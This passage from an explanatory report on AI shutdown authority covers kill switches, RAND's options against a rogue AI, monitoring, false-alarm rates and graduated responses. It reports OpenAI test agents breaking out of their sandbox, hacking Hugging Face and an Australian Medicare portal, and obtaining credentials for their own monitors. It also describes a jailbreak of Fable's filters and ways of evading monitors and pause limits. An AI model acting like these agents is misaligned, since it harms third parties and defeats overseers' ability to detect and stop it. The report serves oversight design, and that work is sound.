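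The June order cut off users in Britain because Anthropic is an American company and controlled the service they were using. Washington could not have done the same to a Chinese developer's service. It also could not have stopped a stolen copy of an American model in a Chinese data centre without help from Chinese officials.

Governments have more reach over a foreign company's models when the company rents machines within their jurisdiction. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented foreign machines supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power, and discusses an American rule of November 2026 that limits how much Chinese firms can rent. It says Chinese firms might move their work from Malaysia to northern Virginia, because the rule doesn't cover machines inside the United States. That would be a failure of export control, but it would help a shutdown authority, since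 American officials could order a cloud company in Virginia to cut off a dangerous model. If the restrictions instead pushed Chinese developers onto their own machines, an American switch would reach fewer of their models.

In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, except that the White House calls the technology "SI", for super intelligence. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each country to be able to alert the other quickly when one of its own models causes a serious incident. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

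In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an investor asks whether the agreement defines an incident, and whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, also quoted there, thinks a hotline could help if agents like those in July broke into sensitive systems in the other country. Without one, he says, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it wasn't launching a deliberate attack.

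The channel might be most useful for preventing that misunderstanding. A country could also use it to ask the other to stop a stolen model, but it would have to explain which machines to look for and perhaps why the model was dangerous, which it might not want a rival to know. The other country would then decide what to do. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included the agreement. Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which makes a shared switch unlikely while he is president.

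### RAND's last resorts

If a dangerous model had spread around the world and no order could reach most of its copies, governments might consider attacking the infrastructure it ran on. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examines three ways of doing so. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Vermeer says that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work. He chose options that the United States might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, and left out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres. He imagines an AI much more dangerous than any known system, one that threatens humanity or the survival of the American government and can keep itself running without human maintenance.

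One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. The explosions would produce electromagnetic pulses, which create sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At its strongest, the pulse could produce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field tenfold, and many data centres might offer similar protection. Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them:

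15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150

The explosions would also have to be spaced out so the atmosphere could recover between them. Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much the pulses would damage computers without trying it. The pulses could wreck power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI, while the AI might survive if it had shielded machines or backups. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate.

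Another option is to shut down the internet, so that the AI couldn't spread or coordinate its copies. Vermeer considers three methods:

- The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that tell other networks where to send traffic. This might make most of the internet unreachable, but many of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes.
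- The 12 organisations that run the internet's root name servers could turn them off. These servers help to translate a website's name into a numerical address. Nine of the 12 have their headquarters in the United States, which makes this the more practical method. Stored copies of the addresses would keep many connections working for about a day, however, and an AI could use the numbers directly.
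- Governments could disconnect the main exchange points and undersea cables. Disabling 10 to 20 of the largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 active exchanges and 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private networks, so some connections would survive.

All three methods would also disrupt payments, public safety, traffic control and military communications. They would at best contain the AI without removing it from the machines it already occupied, and people would have to organise the rest of the response without the internet.

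The third option is to fight the AI with other software. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same machines and use up the computing power, while a "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue system and delete them. Both would need to be good at breaking into computers, and the hunter might need so much independence that people lost control of it too. The hunter's operators could give it whole data centres to run on, an advantage over the rogue AI, which would have to steal computing power. The vermin could carry their own kill switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find it and use it against them. Vermeer thinks software is more likely to work than the other options, but it is also the most speculative.

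Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, which makes preventing such a crisis more important. He assumed an extraordinarily capable opponent that had already spread, so his conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to every escaped model. Today's largest models can't run at useful speed on most phones and laptops, which limits where a full copy could hide. Where authorities can identify specific targets, Vermeer expects other measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, to work better and do less harm. He also argues that governments and companies could act quickly in many places at once if they planned together before a crisis.

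## Would anyone notice and decide in time?

A switch that reaches every copy of a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The time needed to stop a dangerous system has three parts. Detection lasts from the start of the dangerous behaviour until somebody recognises it as a problem. Decision then lasts until a person with the authority to act gives an instruction, and execution lasts from that instruction until the system has stopped.

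time to stop = detection + decision + execution

A better kill switch makes a shutdown faster to carry out, and a law specifying who may order one makes the decision faster. Neither speeds up detection, which took up most of the time in the worst incidents of 2026. Agents can do a lot before anyone notices. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) counts 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or about 160 an hour.

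### Nine days in July

The agents first got confidential settings out of Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, according to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to separate real security warnings from background noise, and that several warnings taken together exposed the intrusion. The company published the disclosure on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

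On Sunday 19 July at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual account activity inside its own network. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face. Its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same attack.

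It took 205 hours from the first leak until a run was first stopped, and 199 of those hours, or 97%, passed before OpenAI's alarm sounded. A perfect switch, pressed the moment the alarm sounded, would have saved the other five and a half hours. That would still have been worthwhile, because in those hours the agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors, and took full control of one of the machines in OpenAI's network.

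In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did discover the intrusion into OpenAI's own network, but by then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days. Most of this chronology also relies on OpenAI's own account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their review does not cover the earlier warnings or the response on 19 and 20 July.

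OpenAI began the shutdown quickly but took a long time to finish it. By 20 July it had blocked any new run of the hacking test. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down everything using the internal model's family, but on 29 July they found another version still running with little traffic. They had missed it even though they were looking for the company's own models on its own machines. Anthropic carried out the June order within hours because the order concerned two products that customers reached through known services.

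### Twelve weeks in Australia

The Medicare case was much slower. An OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia). According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September at 2:42 a.m. local time. The Information Age article draws on e-mails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

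The e-mail went to a public address for security tips. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. They took the portal offline at six that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the e-mail. Somebody in the minister's office had suggested getting advice to the institute "as we will get asked when they were advised".

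OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry in October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's e-mail, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. By September there was no agent left to stop. A central authority with a perfect switch could have closed the hole in the portal, but it would have been 84 days too late to interrupt the intrusion.

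| Case | Detection | Decision | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| July attack | Eight days from the first leak to OpenAI's alarm | Up to five and a half hours, including the first investigation | New test runs blocked by the next day; last known copy found ten days later |
| Medicare portal | Up to 55 days | At least 29 days before OpenAI told the agency, then five more before the agency acted | The same day |
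| June order | A tester found the fault in Fable | The government issued an order on a Friday evening | Hours |

### The alarms that came earlier

OpenAI had several chances to notice in time. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a search for open connections on other machines. Responders traced the sweep to the hacking test and saw that agents were using a shared software server as a message board and as a way into the network. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

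The agents then used the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. Responders investigating the failure found that agents had gained administrator privileges on it. The responders took it offline, built a new one, removed a password that the agents had shared and blocked the routes they had used. The tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again through the rebuilt server.

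The alarm on 27 June worked, but the decision that followed was wrong. The mistake is understandable, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computers, and a port sweep looks like part of the test. The response on 5 July was much more vigorous, but it repaired the server without addressing the agents' behaviour. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance at the time. It also concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. More sensors alone would not have been enough, because somebody also had to understand the warnings.

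### Where money would save the most time

The first thing to fund is monitoring of tests and training, as well as products. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it now watches models in real time during tests, and that this let it warn the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours. Reconstructing events afterwards is slow and expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of old records, using around 7,000 chips. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents by October.

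A second improvement would be to connect developers with victims. Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI had agents using Hugging Face credentials. If both companies had sent such clues to a common office, somebody might have matched them when OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, three days before the match was actually made. This supports the information-gathering half of a control centre. A common office would not have helped with the Medicare portal, where the victim had noticed nothing.

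The office would need people on duty at all hours. It would be a poor investment if it received reports in a general mailbox, however good its switch. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the Australian minister Katy Gallagher admitted that staff checked the public inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. The attack on Hugging Face happened over a weekend, and the company then changed its system so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

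A reporting deadline shortens only the time between discovering an incident and reporting it. Under a 48-hour rule like California's proposal, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare intrusion by 14 August, 27 days sooner than it did but still 57 days after it happened. Companies also disagree about what to report. OpenAI acknowledged that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears in training, testing or use, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Kwon concluded that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

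Responders also need AI tools that will work in an emergency. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. An order that took every frontier model offline could slow the investigation of the emergency that prompted it. Any authority that can issue such an order should therefore make sure that investigators have a separate model ready.

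Some of the money should also go to faster execution, mainly to keeping an up-to-date list of every running copy. OpenAI is building tools that will halt tests across the company by type of task, agent or workload. Such a tool could have greatly shortened July's search for the last copy, if that copy was on the list.

### Why most alarms would be false

More monitoring produces more alarms, and real emergencies are rare. The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose one day in 1,000 holds a real emergency. A monitoring system sounds an alarm on 90% of those days, but also on 1% of ordinary days. Over 100,000 days it would produce:

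- 100 real emergencies, of which it catches 90
- 99,900 ordinary days, on 999 of which it sounds a false alarm

90 / (90 + 999) = 8.3%

So only about 8% of alarms are real, even with 90% sensitivity and a 1% error rate. The system would go off about four times a year, but a correct alarm would come only about once every three years. The people on duty would learn that alarms are usually false. Gallagher's remark about hoaxes describes the same problem on a small scale.

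Actual monitors may miss more than this. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring of one Claude model against 40 specially designed simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring never caught 20 of the attacks and caught eight every time. The other 12 must have been caught between one and nine times out of ten, so the average detection rate was between 23% and 47%. With the hypothetical 1% false alarm rate, between 2% and 4.5% of alarms would be real. Attacks designed to get past a monitor are harder to catch than most ordinary misbehaviour, so the detection rate in everyday use might be higher.

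Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few emergencies. If the first system gave a false alarm on only 0.01% of ordinary days, about 90% of its alarms would be real. One way to get closer to that rate is to use a tripwire, such as a planted password that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Tripwires produce few false alarms, but they miss any agent that doesn't touch them. OpenAI says it is adding similar tripwires.

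The chance that an alarm is real also depends on what else is happening. If emergencies happened on one day in 100 instead of one in 1,000, nearly half of the original system's alarms would be real. After Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown group of agents had broken into its servers, a company testing agents' hacking skills had good reason to take its next alarm more seriously. A central office could help by telling every developer when the danger had risen.

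### Slowing first and stopping later

If an official shuts a model down for everybody whenever the hypothetical alarm sounds, there will be about 11 needless shutdowns for each useful one. This policy is worthwhile only if missing a real emergency is more than 11 times as harmful as a needless shutdown. That is probably true when an agent might seize control of a power grid, but probably not when it may have read some files on a statistics server, especially if hospitals use the same model.

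A graduated response avoids this all-or-nothing choice. The first measure causes little disruption and is easy to undo, so people can take it on weak evidence while they collect better evidence. Suppose staff pause one agent or one test after each alarm, then run a second, independent check that is as accurate as the first. Out of 1,000 alarms, about 83 are real and 917 are false. The second check confirms 75 of the real ones and only nine of the false ones. This raises the share of real emergencies from 8% of all alarms to 89% of confirmed alarms.

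The second check that brings this accuracy also wrongly clears eight real emergencies. OpenAI's new rule deals with this by making a pause the default when people are unsure. Its monitoring of agents' written reasoning should notify staff within 30 minutes of surfacing something suspicious, and the most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If the responders can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, an agent could continue for an hour, or about 160 actions at the pace of the attack on Hugging Face. That is far shorter than nine days, but still long enough to do serious harm.

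The measures themselves already exist. The product called Agent Kill Switch, for example, can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account. What a graduated response adds is an agreed order and a rule for moving up it. One possible version, combining these ideas with the stopping points described earlier, would be:

| Warning sign | Measure | Who acts | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
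| An agent sends an unusual number of requests | Suspend that agent and its passwords | Software, automatically | When staff find an innocent explanation |
| An agent uses a password it was not given or crosses a security boundary | Pause the whole test or the customer's account | The engineer on duty, or software if nobody answers | When staff can show that the alarm was false |
| Agents in several places behave in the same way | Stop the model from using tools, but let people go on asking it questions | The developer's incident team, which also warns other developers and the authorities | When the team has found and fixed the cause |
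| An agent interferes with a shutdown or copies model weights | Shut the model down everywhere | The developer, or a public authority if the developer fails to act | After an outside review |

Anyone who sees the most serious signs first should go directly to the last row. Starting with the mildest measure would waste time and might alert the remaining agents that they had been detected. The agents in July shared discoveries within hours, so pausing one could have taught the rest what to avoid.

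A graduated response can also stall at an early stage. OpenAI took a limited measure on 5 and 6 July by rebuilding its server, then judged the problem solved and resumed the tests. The agents found a new way out almost at once. If the same behaviour returns after a narrow measure, a broader one should therefore follow without another debate about whether the behaviour is serious.

### What markets, a reactor and robotaxis can teach

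Official findings from other industries show what can go wrong when people have to stop a fast system quickly. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital switched on new software, but a technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers. The old code on that server sent out unintended orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm describes more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, which cost Knight over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. Before trading opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the fault, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and people generally didn't read them. Knight had no adequate procedure for such an emergency, and while trying to fix the problem, its staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly.

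The lesson is to tie warnings to automatic limits and to rehearse the response. A rule that halted trading when losses passed a fixed sum could have stopped Knight's server in minutes. But Knight's losses were easy to measure, and the faulty program kept repeating the same mistake. The harm from an AI agent may be much harder to measure while it is happening.

Stock exchanges use fixed limits of this kind for the whole market. Under rules approved by the Securities and Exchange Commission, American stock trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, though neither halt applies near the end of the day. At 20%, the market closes until the next day. These circuit breakers, which halted trading four times in March 2020, escalate with the size of the fall and don't require anyone to make a decision in the middle of a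 panic.

China's experience shows that the choice of limits matters. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute trading halt at 5% and a full closure at 7%. The two limits were so close together that traders hurried to sell before the market shut, and the authorities suspended the system within a week. AI has no equivalent of a public share index to show how dangerous a model has become. But like the Chinese traders, an AI agent that knows the limit might change its behaviour in response, for example by making slightly fewer requests than the number that triggers a pause.

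At Chernobyl in 1986 the emergency stop was defective. The reactor's control rods slowed the nuclear reaction by absorbing neutrons, but they had graphite sections attached below. When operators pressed the emergency button with most of the rods fully raised, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so for the first few seconds the shutdown increased power there. The rods needed about 18 seconds to go all the way in. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, identified this effect as an important factor in the accident in a revised 1992 report, although the group could not say with certainty what started the power surge. Engineers had noticed the effect at another plant in 1983.

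Anyone who designs an AI kill switch should therefore test it in the conditions of a real emergency, for example with thousands of agents running. However, a reactor's physics stays the same from one test to the next, and engineers can calculate the effect of a control rod before moving it, whereas nobody can calculate what a group of agents will do when some of them disappear.

Waymo's remote staff could not keep up with requests from its robotaxis on 20 December 2025, when a power failure put many of San Francisco's traffic lights out of action. The driverless cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo said afterwards that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up. Some cars waited in the road and added to the traffic jams. This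 is Waymo's own explanation, not a regulator's finding.

A control centre could face the same sort of queue. Suppose it has 20 people on duty and each needs five minutes to assess an alarm, so that together they can handle 240 an hour. If a fault in one popular model set off 1,200 alarms at once, as many as there were agents on the July message board, the last would wait five hours. Staff could group alarms with a common cause, and local engineers could deal with the simple ones. The centre must also decide what happens to an agent while its case is in the queue. A car waiting for an answer stays where it is, which is inconvenient but usually safe, whereas an agent will carry on unless somebody has designed it to pause.

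Knight's server, the reactor and Waymo's cars could not plan around their operators, and the cars were requesting help. The agents inside OpenAI's network on 19 July had obtained credentials for the sensors meant to detect them. There is no evidence that they tried to disable the monitoring, but a system with a reason to do so would have lengthened the slowest part of the response. Monitoring should therefore run on separate machines, with passwords that the monitored agents cannot access.

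## Can the switch itself be misused, attacked or wrong?

The June order against Anthropic is the best evidence so far of how quickly, fairly and carefully officials might use a central switch. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, call it the first time the American government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The order is weak evidence about whether a switch could stop a rogue system, because no AI system had escaped human control and officials were worried about people using two models for hacking.

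### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two were the same underlying model. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners, who used it to find and fix flaws in software. Fable went to the public with filters that blocked requests for help with hacking.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable's filters and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended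 Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States. News Times (2026), drawing on a Bloomberg report, says the requirement was to last "until further notice" and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Users lost access at about 10 p.m.

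Restoring access took much longer. Talks in Washington had reached an impasse by 16 June. Two days later, four members of Congress from both parties, including Ted Lieu, sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what criteria he would use to restore access and who in the administration would decide. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again, but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the order completely on 30 June, and Fable was back the next day.

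The models were off less than five hours after the letter arrived, but Anthropic needed 18 days to get permission to switch both back on. During those 18 days it trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government expanded early access to future models, dedicated staff and computing time for joint research. Some of these commitments continued earlier work, and they may be good policy. But Anthropic was negotiating while it needed the government's permission to sell its best products, so an official with a switch can obtain concessions that no law requires.

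### What the jailbreak showed

David Sacks, who made the administration's case publicly, said the jailbreak broke through the guardrails that separated Fable from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this when discussing the jailbreak. Lutnick warned in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

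Anthropic tested whether other models could reproduce Amazon's findings, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, security expert Katie Moussouris describes the method in Amazon's paper. When Amazon's researchers asked Fable to review code for security issues, it refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned its answer into scripts that tested the fixes. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. Anthropic chose her to review the paper, but she also sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee.

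On the published evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this particular jailbreak, but officials had a more general reason to worry. Fable and Mythos were the same model, so a better jailbreak might have unlocked abilities that no weaker model had, and tests on a few easy flaws can't rule that out. But the same risk existed before the release, and a source close to Anthropic says the government knew about the release and did not oppose it. The risk also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos, whose approved users didn't need a jailbreak. The suspicion about China might, though that account comes from unnamed sources.

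### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several problems with applying it here. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from a limited set of countries, but his order applied to British and Canadian users as well as Russian ones. The regulations also exempt some widely distributed software, and Anthropic could plausibly have claimed that exemption.

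A more basic difficulty is whether using Fable counts as exporting it. Under the department's rules, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer, not the model's weights, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could argue that foreigners might use enough answers to train a rival model, a practice called distillation. However, the rules don't treat giving a foreigner a program's machine-readable code as this kind of export, even though an expert can, with effort, work out the original code from it. Rozenshtein points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because they had not traditionally covered it.

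These doubts did not slow the shutdown, because Anthropic complied before disputing the order. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Lutnick lifted the order a week later. An order this short-lived can achieve its purpose before a judge has time to decide whether it was lawful.

### Who was harmed

Most users probably lost little, because Fable had been available for only three days and Anthropic's other models stayed online. People who defend computer systems had more to lose. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, reports that an earlier version of Mythos had found 271 bugs that the Firefox team fixed in a single release. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and 97 of the flaws (about 6%) had been repaired.

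The low repair rate makes the effect of the order harder to judge. If there were too few people to fix flaws, a two-and-a-half-week pause in finding new ones may have done little harm. But a model that can "fix this code" also helps with repairs. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders eventually signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. The signatories and their supporters described work the models could do but did not cite attacks that had succeeded because the models were unavailable, which would be difficult to identify.

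The order also worried American allies, some of whom were using Mythos to look for flaws in important systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warning that a country dependent on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight". A week earlier, the Trump administration had told its national security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system their staff relied on. It then required Anthropic to cut off American allies in much the same way. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* reports that by late July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio was telling American diplomats to play down foreign fears of a "kill switch".

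### Was Anthropic singled out?

There are good reasons to suspect that the June order was a misuse. The administration had already blacklisted Anthropic during the company's dispute with the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* notes that the order did not cover OpenAI's similar tools for finding flaws. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official complained that Anthropic had betrayed people in the administration who wanted to give it another chance.

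There is also evidence of a genuine security concern. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Anthropic had told officials that it was giving Mythos to about 50 more organisations, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the officials suspected of ties to China. An official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level.

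Officials never published a threshold, so nobody outside the government can check that last claim. Krikorian cites tests in which the British AI Security Institute gave two models ten attempts each at a simulated cyberattack. An earlier version of Mythos succeeded three times and GPT-5.5 twice. Ten attempts are too few to show which was better, and Mythos 5 is newer than the version tested, but the results don't suggest an obvious threshold. The government's motives were probably mixed, but a published standard would have let outsiders check whether it was applying the same rule to everyone.

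### When the shutdown itself goes wrong

A central switch can also do harm when nobody is abusing it. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Windows security software. The update called for 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20, and computers crashed when they tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By Microsoft's estimate it had affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. Technicians had to repair many of the affected machines by hand. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online ten days later.

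CrowdStrike's checking program missed the fault because it was built on the same mistaken assumption about the 21st item. The company also sent this kind of update to all its customers at once. If it had sent the update to 1% of the affected machines first and waited for the result, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

An AI shutdown command would also reach many machines at once, and it could shut down the wrong model or the software that engineers need to repair the fault. If the command only makes a developer's servers refuse requests, engineers can reverse it fairly easily. A faulty update to the licensing system on AI chips could be more like the CrowdStrike failure and require technicians to visit data centres to revive the hardware.

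Testing a shutdown command on 1% of a model's servers for five minutes would catch some of these mistakes. So would having the operator read the model's name and version back to the person giving the order, which takes seconds. In a fast-moving attack, staff might reasonably skip the five-minute test, but only if they had already rehearsed the same command.

### Attacks on the shutdown channel

Anyone who could forge a shutdown order could take a competitor's product or an enemy's defences offline without breaking into the model itself. An attacker might also want to block a genuine order to keep a dangerous system running. If the channel that carries these orders gave its users wide access to a developer's machines, intruders might use it to steal the model's weights. Even without access to the channel, an attacker could fake an incident to persuade officials to send a real order.

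People have already attacked emergency shutdown systems in industry. In 2017, hackers put malicious software called Triton into the safety controllers of a refinery outside the United States. According to an indictment that the US Justice Department made public in 2022, they had designed it to stop the safety systems from working. Instead, it accidentally caused a fault that triggered two emergency shutdowns.

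Digital signatures, like those on the proposed chip licences, make orders harder to forge. A unique number and a time limit on each order would stop anyone from reusing a genuine one. But anyone who steals the signing key can sign any order, so it is safer to divide the power among several keys held by different people on separate systems.

Requiring more keys can also make it harder to send a genuine order. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a thief steals any particular key, and a 5% chance that any particular key-holder is unreachable in an emergency. If these events are independent, the chances are:

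| Who must sign | Chance that a thief can forge an order in a given year | Chance that a genuine order cannot go out |
|---|---|---|
| One key-holder | 1% | 5% |
| Both of two key-holders | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three key-holders | 0.03% | 0.7% |

Under these assumptions, requiring any two of three keys is safer in both respects than relying on a single key-holder. The advantage would shrink if all three keys were on the same government network, because one intruder might then steal them all. The developer should also remain free to stop its own model without anyone else's signature.

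Offline confirmation protects against an intruder who controls the network. Before acting, the developer's duty engineer calls the authority on a number both sides agreed on in advance, and the official gives a code kept on paper. The engineer calls back because an attacker can imitate an official's voice or e-mail address. Anthropic had little reason to doubt that Lutnick's letter was genuine, since it had already been talking to officials that day, but in another emergency an unexpected message might be the first contact.

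The channel should also be able to do as little as possible. If it can only stop a model, and cannot read the weights or restart anything, an intruder who gets into it can cause an outage but not steal the model.

### When other people rely on the model

Researchers at the University of California San Diego later estimated that the CrowdStrike failure disrupted services at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they examined. Some of the affected services helped staff look up patient records or monitor patients. The researchers observed the hospitals' systems from outside, and CrowdStrike rejected their findings.

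If a hospital uses an AI model to summarise records, a shutdown means doctors have to read the records themselves. This is slower but manageable if they can still open the originals, and more dangerous if the hospital has cut staff because the model saved time. An electricity company that uses a model to predict demand can return to an older forecasting method, provided somebody has kept it working. Security teams may have the least time to adjust, because attackers can keep using open-weight models that the shutdown order doesn't reach.

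A fallback model reduces the disruption of a shutdown. Fable already has a limited version of this. When its filters block a request, the service sends it to the older Opus 4.8 and tells the user. A developer could prepare a similar fallback for an emergency. The fallback model should have passed its own safety tests. Essential services should also have a fallback from another developer, in case the shutdown order covers everything the first developer sells.

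Exempting hospitals from a shutdown would be harder. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality in June, and it might be no better at identifying emergency rooms at short notice. The 26 June list of approved organisations shows that exemptions are possible, but it took two weeks. Officials could draw up such a list in advance. If the model is acting dangerously, though, exempting a hospital would leave the dangerous model running there.

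### Safeguards and their cost in speed

Most protections against a bad shutdown order need not delay a good one by much, provided people set them up beforehand.

| Safeguard | Main risk it reduces | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Published standards for issuing and lifting orders | Political or selective use | Little in a clear case, but possible argument over an unfamiliar danger |
| Two-party authorisation, with a call back | Forged orders and mistakes | Perhaps 15 minutes if both parties are on duty |
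| Prompt court review | Abuse and unlawful orders | None if the order stays in force; hours if a judge must approve it first |
| Expiry dates | A temporary measure becoming permanent | None at the start, but officials need time to prepare a renewal |
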